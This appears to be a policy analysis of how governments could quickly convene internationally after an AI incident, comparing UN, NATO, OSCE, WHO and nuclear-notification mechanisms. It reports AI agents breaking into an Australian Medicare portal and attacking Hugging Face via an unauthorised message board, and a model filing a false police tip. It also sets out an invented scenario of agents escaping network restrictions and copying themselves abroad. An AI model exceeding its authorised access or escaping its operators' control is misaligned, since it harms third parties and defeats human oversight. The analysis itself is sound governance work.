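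The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss AI with each other and with companies, researchers and campaigners. The founding resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The resolution contains no procedure for calling an emergency session of either body.

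Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" and that the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, Xinhua reported. The Panel can also publish more often than once a year. In September, when the General Assembly opened, the Panel published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

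That was still about two months after the attack. The Panel's forty scientists could hold a video call within a day, and even a short joint assessment would help ambassadors who cannot judge technical evidence themselves. But the Panel has no power to demand records from a company, so its speed would depend on what the developer or the victim chose to share.

The Dialogue would be harder to use in an emergency. Governments prepare for it months ahead, and its co-chairs end it with a summary instead of putting a decision to a vote.

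### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests that its members focus more on comparing test methods than on handling emergencies.

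The network's staff may still be the most useful people to call first. Some of the institutes have tested models before release, so they could help a government judge whether a company's warning was credible. But the institutes cannot commit their governments to anything, and no member has a formal right to summon the rest. The British and French institutes could alert their ministers, who could then request a Security Council meeting under Rule 2.

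### Hotlines, old and new

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to warn each other about cyber incidents as well. The UN has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents since May 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined it. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network has caused a cyber incident, so a government could use the directory without waiting for an agreement on AI.

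The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel specifically for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal. Less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced they would create the channel. China's one-page statement was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

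ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government promising one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference is probably just branding. But neither quoted statement defines an incident, and a channel is of little use if the two sides have different ideas of what to report.

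In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would also share testing methods.

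Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, but the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention the channel. Officials may be working out the details in private.

A hotline is also useful only if officials are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. The balloon episode supports this view, since officials who speak every month are more likely to take a call during a crisis.

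The American and Chinese governments would have no duty to pass a warning on to anyone else. Australia, whose health data an OpenAI agent reached in June 2026, would learn of a warning through this channel only if one of the two governments chose to share it.

### The Paris Call's promise of alerts

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty politicians, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss advanced AI. Macron said afterwards that everyone had made commitments, including to share alerts better after serious incidents. The meeting's declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is more cautious.

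The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes rapid alert systems as "essential". Its signatories only "recognize the value" of steps toward building them: agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for sending an alert and names no office to receive one.

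*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six initial government signatories. The Dutch list, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

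Two other promises in the declaration may matter more in a crisis. Governments committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, so an engineer could warn officials even if the company wanted to wait. Developers committed to keeping the ability to shut down models they control. A warning could therefore lead to action before any governments met, provided the company still controlled the model.

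The table applies the five questions to each arrangement.

| | Who can start it? | What threshold? | Must anyone meet? | How soon? | What can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Its own members | None for a brief | No | No deadline | Nothing; it advises |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody, between sessions | None | Only at planned sessions | On dates set in advance | Nothing binding |
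| Network of institutes | Any member, informally | None | No | No deadline | Nothing; members compare findings |
| US–China channel (planned) | Either government | A "serious" incident | No | "Quickly", in Bessent's account | Nothing by itself |
| Paris Call alerts (promised) | Signatory governments and companies | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, or signs of serious harm | No | "Timely", with no set hours | Nothing |

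### The emergency platform that governments turned down

In September 2021, Guterres had proposed something much closer to a convening right in *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the UN's future. He wanted an "emergency platform" for crises too large and complicated for any one agency. It would start automatically once a crisis was big enough, whatever the cause, and bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts. The obvious reason for the proposal was the UN's scattered response to COVID-19.

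UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out the details of his proposed Emergency Platform in a policy brief in March 2023. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform. Before using that authority, he would consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council, the countries most affected and the relevant agencies. The platform would be temporary and have no permanent staff. His examples of suitable crises included pandemics, major disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events, so a serious AI incident would probably have qualified.

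Some governments feared that the platform would duplicate the work of existing bodies or override them. Others worried that a Secretary-General could declare an emergency inside a country against that country's wishes, or use the platform to intervene in conflicts that were the Security Council's responsibility. Governments also disagreed about how severe a crisis had to be to justify using the platform, and about who should decide that.

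Guterres tried to meet these concerns in 2023 by promising that the platform would respect sovereignty and existing mandates. But the first draft of the Pact for the Future, the agreement world leaders adopted in September 2024, only asked him to prepare protocols for such platforms and submit them to governments for consideration. The final text drops the platform and asks the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and in consultation with governments. It also says that an armed conflict is not, by itself, such a shock.

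The loss of the platform is limited, because a Secretary-General can still invite anyone to an emergency meeting without permission. The platform would have added a list of participants, agreed procedures and an expectation that people would come, all useful on the first day of a crisis, when officials would otherwise spend hours deciding whom to invite. It would also have brought companies and governments into the same meeting, which neither Article 99 nor NATO's Article 4 does.

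### A framework within a year, and a definition of an incident

In November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for the most capable systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight.

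A year is very little time to agree on that framework. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, then took eleven months to settle their terms, even though neither body has regulatory power. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December, so someone else would have to get the framework adopted. The elements he listed to the Council did not include a rule for calling emergency meetings. Such a rule might be one of the easier parts to agree on, since it would not limit what any company could build.

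Such a rule would need a threshold, and the people who briefed the Council in September had asked for shared definitions and faster reporting. Amodei's version, a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", as Xinhua summarised it, would cover only a few events. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A convening right that covered only incidents would often come too late. Article 99 avoids this problem by covering anything that "may threaten" peace.

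Some AI companies already face deadlines for reporting incidents to regulators. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither requires the regulator that receives a report to tell foreign governments. An international agreement could add that requirement without requiring a new report from companies.

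### What researchers have proposed

In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. Their statement, which Bengio and others signed, called for every country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for an international body to bring those authorities together. Governments would agree beforehand on registering models, on which test results would trigger a response ("tripwires") and on what that response would be.

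Invoking Article 99 can look like an accusation, which is one reason for holding back from it. Tripwires would remove that reason, because a test result would start the process and nobody would have to accuse anybody. But someone has to run the test and report the result honestly, and a developer in a close race would have a strong motive to interpret a borderline result as a pass.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, covers the steps before any international meeting: detecting a loss of control, escalating the warning to the right people, and containing the system. International convening rights are part of escalation, so they don't help when a company has not noticed that it has lost control of a system.

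William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave a broader reason to prepare in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that once AI can do most research itself, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would then face many hard decisions in quick succession, with institutions that still worked at human speed. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, governments would need a body that could meet repeatedly as the facts changed, rather than a single emergency meeting. Even if progress is much slower, preparing a list of contacts and an agenda takes little work.

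### Two models from health and nuclear safety

AI has no equivalent of the WHO's technical alarm system for disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. If the WHO hears about an outbreak from another source, such as a doctor or journalist, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

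The WHO's Director-General can then call together an emergency committee of independent experts. The affected country may put its case to them, but it cannot stop the meeting. The committee advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, a viral disease, although nine of the committee's fifteen members had reportedly opposed it. The recommendations that follow a declaration are not binding.

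This arrangement lets an official declare an emergency that an embarrassed government would prefer to avoid, but it can still be slow. The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree, so the declaration came eight days later. Copying the arrangement for AI would require an equivalent of the Director-General as well as a group of experts. The UN's Scientific Panel could supply the experts, but no official has the authority to summon them and declare an AI emergency.

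The nuclear model works without such an official. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident by the end of September, and it took effect a month later.

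The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must promptly answer requests for more information, and every party must keep a contact point available at all hours. The convention doesn't require a meeting, but a government that wanted one would have facts to bring to it.

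For AI, the nuclear model is probably the easier of the two to negotiate, because no international official would judge whether a government had an emergency. The planned US–China channel is a two-country version of it. The model's weak point is detection. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet help. An AI agent that attacks a foreign company also leaves traces on the victim's computers, as one did at Hugging Face, but a system that evades its operators inside a laboratory may leave nothing that another country could find.

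### American opposition, sovereignty and secrets

The United States is the main obstacle to any formal right to convene states over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

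The United States seems to accept that warning other governments is different from being governed by them, since it proposed the incident channel with China. But it can decide case by case what to report through that channel, and it has been much warier of giving an international official a role. In July 2025 it rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations as a threat to its sovereignty, although the WHO's recommendations are not binding. The United States would therefore be more likely to accept a convening right held by governments, like NATO's Article 4, than one held by the head of a new agency.

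Smaller countries have a different worry about sovereignty: that powerful governments will use emergencies to make decisions for them. Giving every country the same right to call a meeting would ease this worry. Smaller countries would also gain from a right to an explanation when an AI agent enters a government's database from abroad, since the agent has already violated that government's control over its own affairs. Without that right, a small country has to rely on the goodwill of the company behind the agent and the company's home government.

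Companies have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of an incident could reveal an unfixed security flaw, help a competitor or invite lawsuits. The nuclear convention allows a government to provide information in confidence, and an AI agreement could do the same. It could also limit the first report to what happened, which systems were affected and whether the danger was continuing. Delangue wants developers to hand over full records of an agent's actions. Those could go to the victim and a national AI institute instead of to every government.

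Military secrets would be harder to accommodate. The nuclear convention does not oblige states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily. The United States and China would probably insist on a similar exemption for military AI. Other governments would then have no right to be told about some of the systems that could harm them most.

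## How each right would perform in an AI crisis measured in days

None of the AI channels created since 2024 requires a government to meet, so a country hit by a fast AI incident today would have to rely on the older rights. The table compares them by holder, threshold, duty to meet, speed and power. Speed has two columns because a quick meeting does not always lead to a quick decision.

| Right | Who holds it? | What threshold? | Must the body meet? | Request to meeting | Meeting to decision | What can it decide? |
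|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 99 | The UN Secretary-General | In the holder's opinion, a matter may threaten peace | Yes, under Rule 3 | 0 days (Congo) to 2 days (Iran, Gaza) | Under a day (Congo) to 7 days (Iran); none over Gaza | Anything up to binding orders, subject to the veto |
| Article 35 and Rule 2 | Any UN member; any Council member | Possible friction between states; none for Council members | Yes, under Rules 2 and 3 | 11 hours (Korea, 1950) to 17 days (North Korea, 2014) | 4 hours (Korea) to 83 days (COVID-19) | The same |
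| Arria formula | Any Council member | A subject within the Council's remit | No | Same day (Syria, 2018) | No decision possible | Nothing |
| Emergency special session | Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members | Permanent members' disagreement has stopped the Council from acting | Yes | 1 day (Ukraine, 2022) | 2 days (Ukraine) | Recommendations |
| NATO Article 4 | Any ally | One ally's opinion that a member is under threat | The allies must consult | 0 days (Poland, 2025) to 4 days (Estonia, 2025) | Same day for a statement; 9 days for military help (Turkey, 2003) | Whatever no ally blocks |
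| Vienna Document | Any OSCE state | Unusual and significant military activity | Yes | 7 days to a meeting of all states (Ukraine, 2021 and 2022) | None adopted in 2022 | Recommendations, by consensus |

### A three-day incident

Suppose an American company is testing several thousand AI agents. Just after midnight on a Monday, New York time, some of them get past the company's network restrictions and copy themselves onto rented servers abroad. By Tuesday morning they have scrambled patient records in Latvian hospitals. Later that day they bring down a payments network in Kenya, and on Wednesday they disable the software that schedules ships at a Brazilian port. The company can't stop the copies because they no longer run on its machines. By midnight on Wednesday most of the damage is done.

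Suppose also that everyone responds well. The company notices after twelve hours and takes another twelve to tell the governments concerned. The news takes twelve more to reach someone who can ask for an international meeting, and by then it is noon on Tuesday.

Latvia has more options than the other two victims. It sits on the Security Council until the end of 2027 and belongs to NATO and the OSCE. If it asked for an "immediate" Council meeting under Rule 2, it would probably get one by noon on Wednesday. The United States could object to the meeting's title but could not veto the agenda. Kenya and Brazil would have to rely on Article 35 and describe the incident as a source of friction with the United States, which they might not want to do.

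The Secretary-General could write to the Council under Article 99 on Tuesday afternoon, but this would add little once Latvia had asked. The letter would matter more if the agents had not affected Latvia, because it could bring the incident before the Council without Kenya or Brazil having to accuse anyone.

The most useful thing the Council could do is order every government to have the data centres on its territory disconnect copies of the AI system and keep the records of what those copies did. This job would suit an international body because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, copies spread over many computers would almost certainly not stay within one country. But technicians could start disconnecting servers as soon as they knew which ones to look for, without waiting for ambassadors to agree on a text.

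NATO could meet sooner than the Council. Noon in New York is early evening in Brussels, and the allies met late at night in 2012 after the shelling of a Turkish town. The allies could send Latvia technical help, and the Americans would be there to explain what they knew. Kenya and Brazil, which are not members, would get nothing from this meeting. The allies might also act faster if they had authorised someone in advance to send help. The commander who launched Eastern Sentry two days after drones entered Poland had been authorised in advance.

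The other procedures would be less useful. An engineer from the company could brief Council members at an Arria-formula meeting on Wednesday, but the members could not decide anything there. If a permanent member vetoed a resolution on Thursday, the General Assembly could open an emergency session on Friday and would probably vote after the weekend. The Vienna Document does not apply to a private company's software. Even if it did, the United States would have until noon on Thursday to answer Latvia's first question.

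### How long the early stages took in 2026

The first 36 hours of this timetable are the least realistic part. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

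Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on almost 100 pages of messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June. By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident, found while reviewing "billions" of old training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later.

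The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm that the flaw was real until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute, which its counterparts abroad would presumably have asked for information.

OpenAI says it took the 29 days because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the Australian government a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Government agencies can be just as slow. Over seven years, Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches of its own to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an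 audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

The police in Philadelphia had a similar wait. Anthropic had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip and two days before the company published its own report on the incident.

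An older incident took even longer to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases where they had broken into real systems during security tests. The search missed some records, and the company found a January break-in only in August or later, at least six months after it happened. It then widened the search to 481 million records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

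### How much a faster meeting would save

The next table adds up the delay in two versions of the invented incident, one in which everyone responds well and one in which the company and the governments are as slow as they were over the Medicare breach. Both versions allow two days for the meeting to be held, the longest wait after any of the accepted Article 99 letters, and one more day for a decision.

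| Stage | Everyone responds well | At the pace of the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | ½ day | 54 days |
| The company tells a government | ½ day | 29 days |
| Someone who can call a meeting learns of it | ½ day | 9 days |
| The body meets | 2 days | 2 days |
| The body decides | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 4½ days | 95 days |

A new right to a meeting on the day of the request would save two days in each column. In the good case, that is 44 per cent of the delay, and the decision would come at noon on Wednesday instead of Friday, while the agents are still doing damage. At the Medicare pace, it is 2 per cent of the delay, and the decision would still come three months too late. A faster meeting is therefore worth having only if reporting is already fast.

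Better monitoring would save far more time. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If that had happened within a day, the total would have fallen by 53 days. A legal reporting deadline, even one of 24 hours, would not have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

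The Medicare timeline is too pessimistic for an incident that does obvious damage, because a hospital would notice missing records much sooner than a statistics office noticed an intruder. The attack on Hugging Face is a better guide. Hugging Face made it public around 16 July. OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, twelve days after the attack began. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about it on 24 July. So once an incident is public, even a government on the other side of the world can react within days.

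Twelve days would still be far too long in the invented incident. Latvia would know that its hospitals had failed but not why, and would probably suspect Russia first. It could call a NATO meeting within hours, but the allies might spend it discussing how to respond to the wrong country. A call from the American company to the Latvian authorities would do more good than the meeting and should come first.

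### Would a convening right make companies report sooner?

Supporters of a convening right could object that the arithmetic assumes the stages are independent. A company might report earlier if it expected governments to meet about its agents and ask why they had heard so late. Governments would also have a reason to staff an office around the clock to receive such reports, and someone on duty there could have read OpenAI's email in minutes.

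This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Article 99 has existed since 1945 without making early warning routine, and governments resisted most attempts to change that. The discoveries of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI found the Australian breaches when publicity over Hugging Face prompted it to search its old records. Anthropic found the records it had missed when it was preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

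A convening right might even make companies report more slowly. OpenAI held back its report for a month to make it complete, even though only a few security staff were going to read it. If it had expected ambassadors to discuss the report in New York, its lawyers would probably have wanted more time. A reporting deadline, with a promise that early reports may be incomplete, seems more likely to create a habit of prompt reporting.

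The case for a public record is better. Australians got one through a senator's request on 23 November, 157 days after the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that other governments heard about the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. Albanese needed no convening right to reach them, but the timing was lucky, since he would not have had that audience in March.

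An early record also lets people compare a company's accounts over time. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed "credentials", such as passwords and access keys. By the end of the month, it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but a government deciding how to protect its systems needs to know about such a change at once.

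Publicity also has a drawback. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A meeting about an ongoing incident would have to be at least partly closed.

The best argument for a convening right is that it could make a reluctant state answer. The Vienna Document has a poor record of doing this, but its hardest cases involved a government preparing an invasion. A government whose company has lost control of some software has much less to hide and would like others to believe it was an accident. Once exposed, OpenAI apologised, agreed to send a senior executive to answer questions in the Australian parliament, and offered in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help develop ways for companies and governments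 to disclose such incidents. The American government might be similarly forthcoming if it had a duty to reply.

### Who should be able to call the meeting

For an incident that is already doing damage, the right to convene works best when any state can invoke it. A country whose hospitals have failed will know before anyone at the UN in New York, and it won't need persuading that the matter is urgent.

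However, governments may not want to use the right against a friendly country. Albanese called the Medicare breach unacceptable, but after OpenAI apologised he described the company as constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A smaller country that depended on American technology or protection would have even more reason to settle the matter quietly.

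An official such as the UN Secretary-General can raise an incident even when the victims would rather not, but only after learning of it. Nobody in the Australian government knew of the Medicare breach for 83 days, so Guterres could hardly have warned anyone about it during that time.

Scientists would be better at recognising a danger that has not hurt anyone yet, such as a test in which a model copies itself out of a laboratory. But the UN's panel would need a way to decide quickly, and companies and ministries would lobby its members if they had the power to summon governments. It might be wiser to ask the panel to say in writing, within a day, whether a warning is credible, and to let the meeting go ahead without waiting for the answer.

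### What should trigger a meeting

Experts would argue at length over a trigger based on intent, such as whether an AI system "meant" to escape. Governments can agree more quickly on what a system has done. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a model from public health, the annex to the International Health Regulations that tells governments when to notify the WHO. A government must notify if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

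An AI version could use four criteria: the system has caused serious harm or soon could, it is still running outside its operators' control, it has affected another country, or it is spreading to new computers. The developer's government would have to inform any affected country if one criterion were met, and any state could call a meeting if at least two were.

Among the incidents of 2026, the false police tip gets no yes answers, because an American company's model sent it to an American police force and it did no harm. The Medicare breach gets one, for crossing a border, so Australia would have been entitled to a warning but not a meeting. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have passed the threshold while it was under way, because the agents were outside OpenAI's control and the platform is partly French. The invented incident gets four yes answers.

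Someone still has to answer the questions honestly, so the government calling the meeting should give its answers in writing, and the developer's government should have to reply within hours. The Vienna Document allows 48 hours for a reply, which would use up most of a three-day crisis.

### When the company's home country has a veto

In the invented incident, the United States could veto any resolution, but it would have good reason to support an order to disconnect the copies, because they could attack American systems next. It would be much less likely to support a resolution that blamed the company, sent investigators to its offices or made it hand over the model. If the company were Chinese, China would probably make the same distinction.

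The veto therefore matters most when the Council tries to find out what happened. Under the great powers' statement of 1945, it applies even to a decision to investigate. The company and its government would hold most of the evidence, and the Council could not make them share it.

The Charter contains a partial remedy, though members have seldom followed it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, including on whether to investigate it. If Kenya brought a formal dispute against the United States, it could argue that the Americans had no vote on an inquiry. The United States would presumably deny that there was a dispute. The rule also doesn't apply to binding measures against a threat to peace, so a permanent member could still veto an order to disconnect servers.

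Governments could avoid the veto by creating a right to convene a less powerful body. For example, they could agree that any one of them can call the others' cyber agencies and AI institutes to a video conference within six hours. The participants could share technical details and ask each other for help, but not give orders. In the first three days, Latvia would mainly need to know what was attacking its hospitals and which servers to block, and technical staff could tell it that without a Council resolution.

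This would work only if both the United States and China took part, and neither is certain to. They may prefer their own planned channel.

### Too many meetings, or too few

Without a threshold, governments could call AI meetings very often. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI agents entered, tried to enter or misused the systems of about a dozen outside organisations. If ministers had met over each incident, they would soon have started sending deputies. NATO members have invoked Article 4 nine times since 1949, and Rutte reportedly worried that even this was becoming too frequent.

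Requiring two yeses would exclude most of these cases. Keeping the meetings technical would also help, because a false alarm would take up an afternoon for a few specialists and embarrass no one. Ministers could join only if the specialists asked for them. Frequent technical meetings might even be useful, since the participants would get to know each other and identify outdated telephone numbers.

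Underuse may be the bigger risk. Australia had a foreign company's agent inside a government system but did not call other states together, and France waited more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face for its Council meeting. Governments could guard against this by making the technical meeting automatic whenever a developer's report contained two yes answers, just as the General Assembly now automatically holds a debate after a veto. Someone outside the company would need the power to check its answers, as with the tripwires that scientists proposed in Venice.
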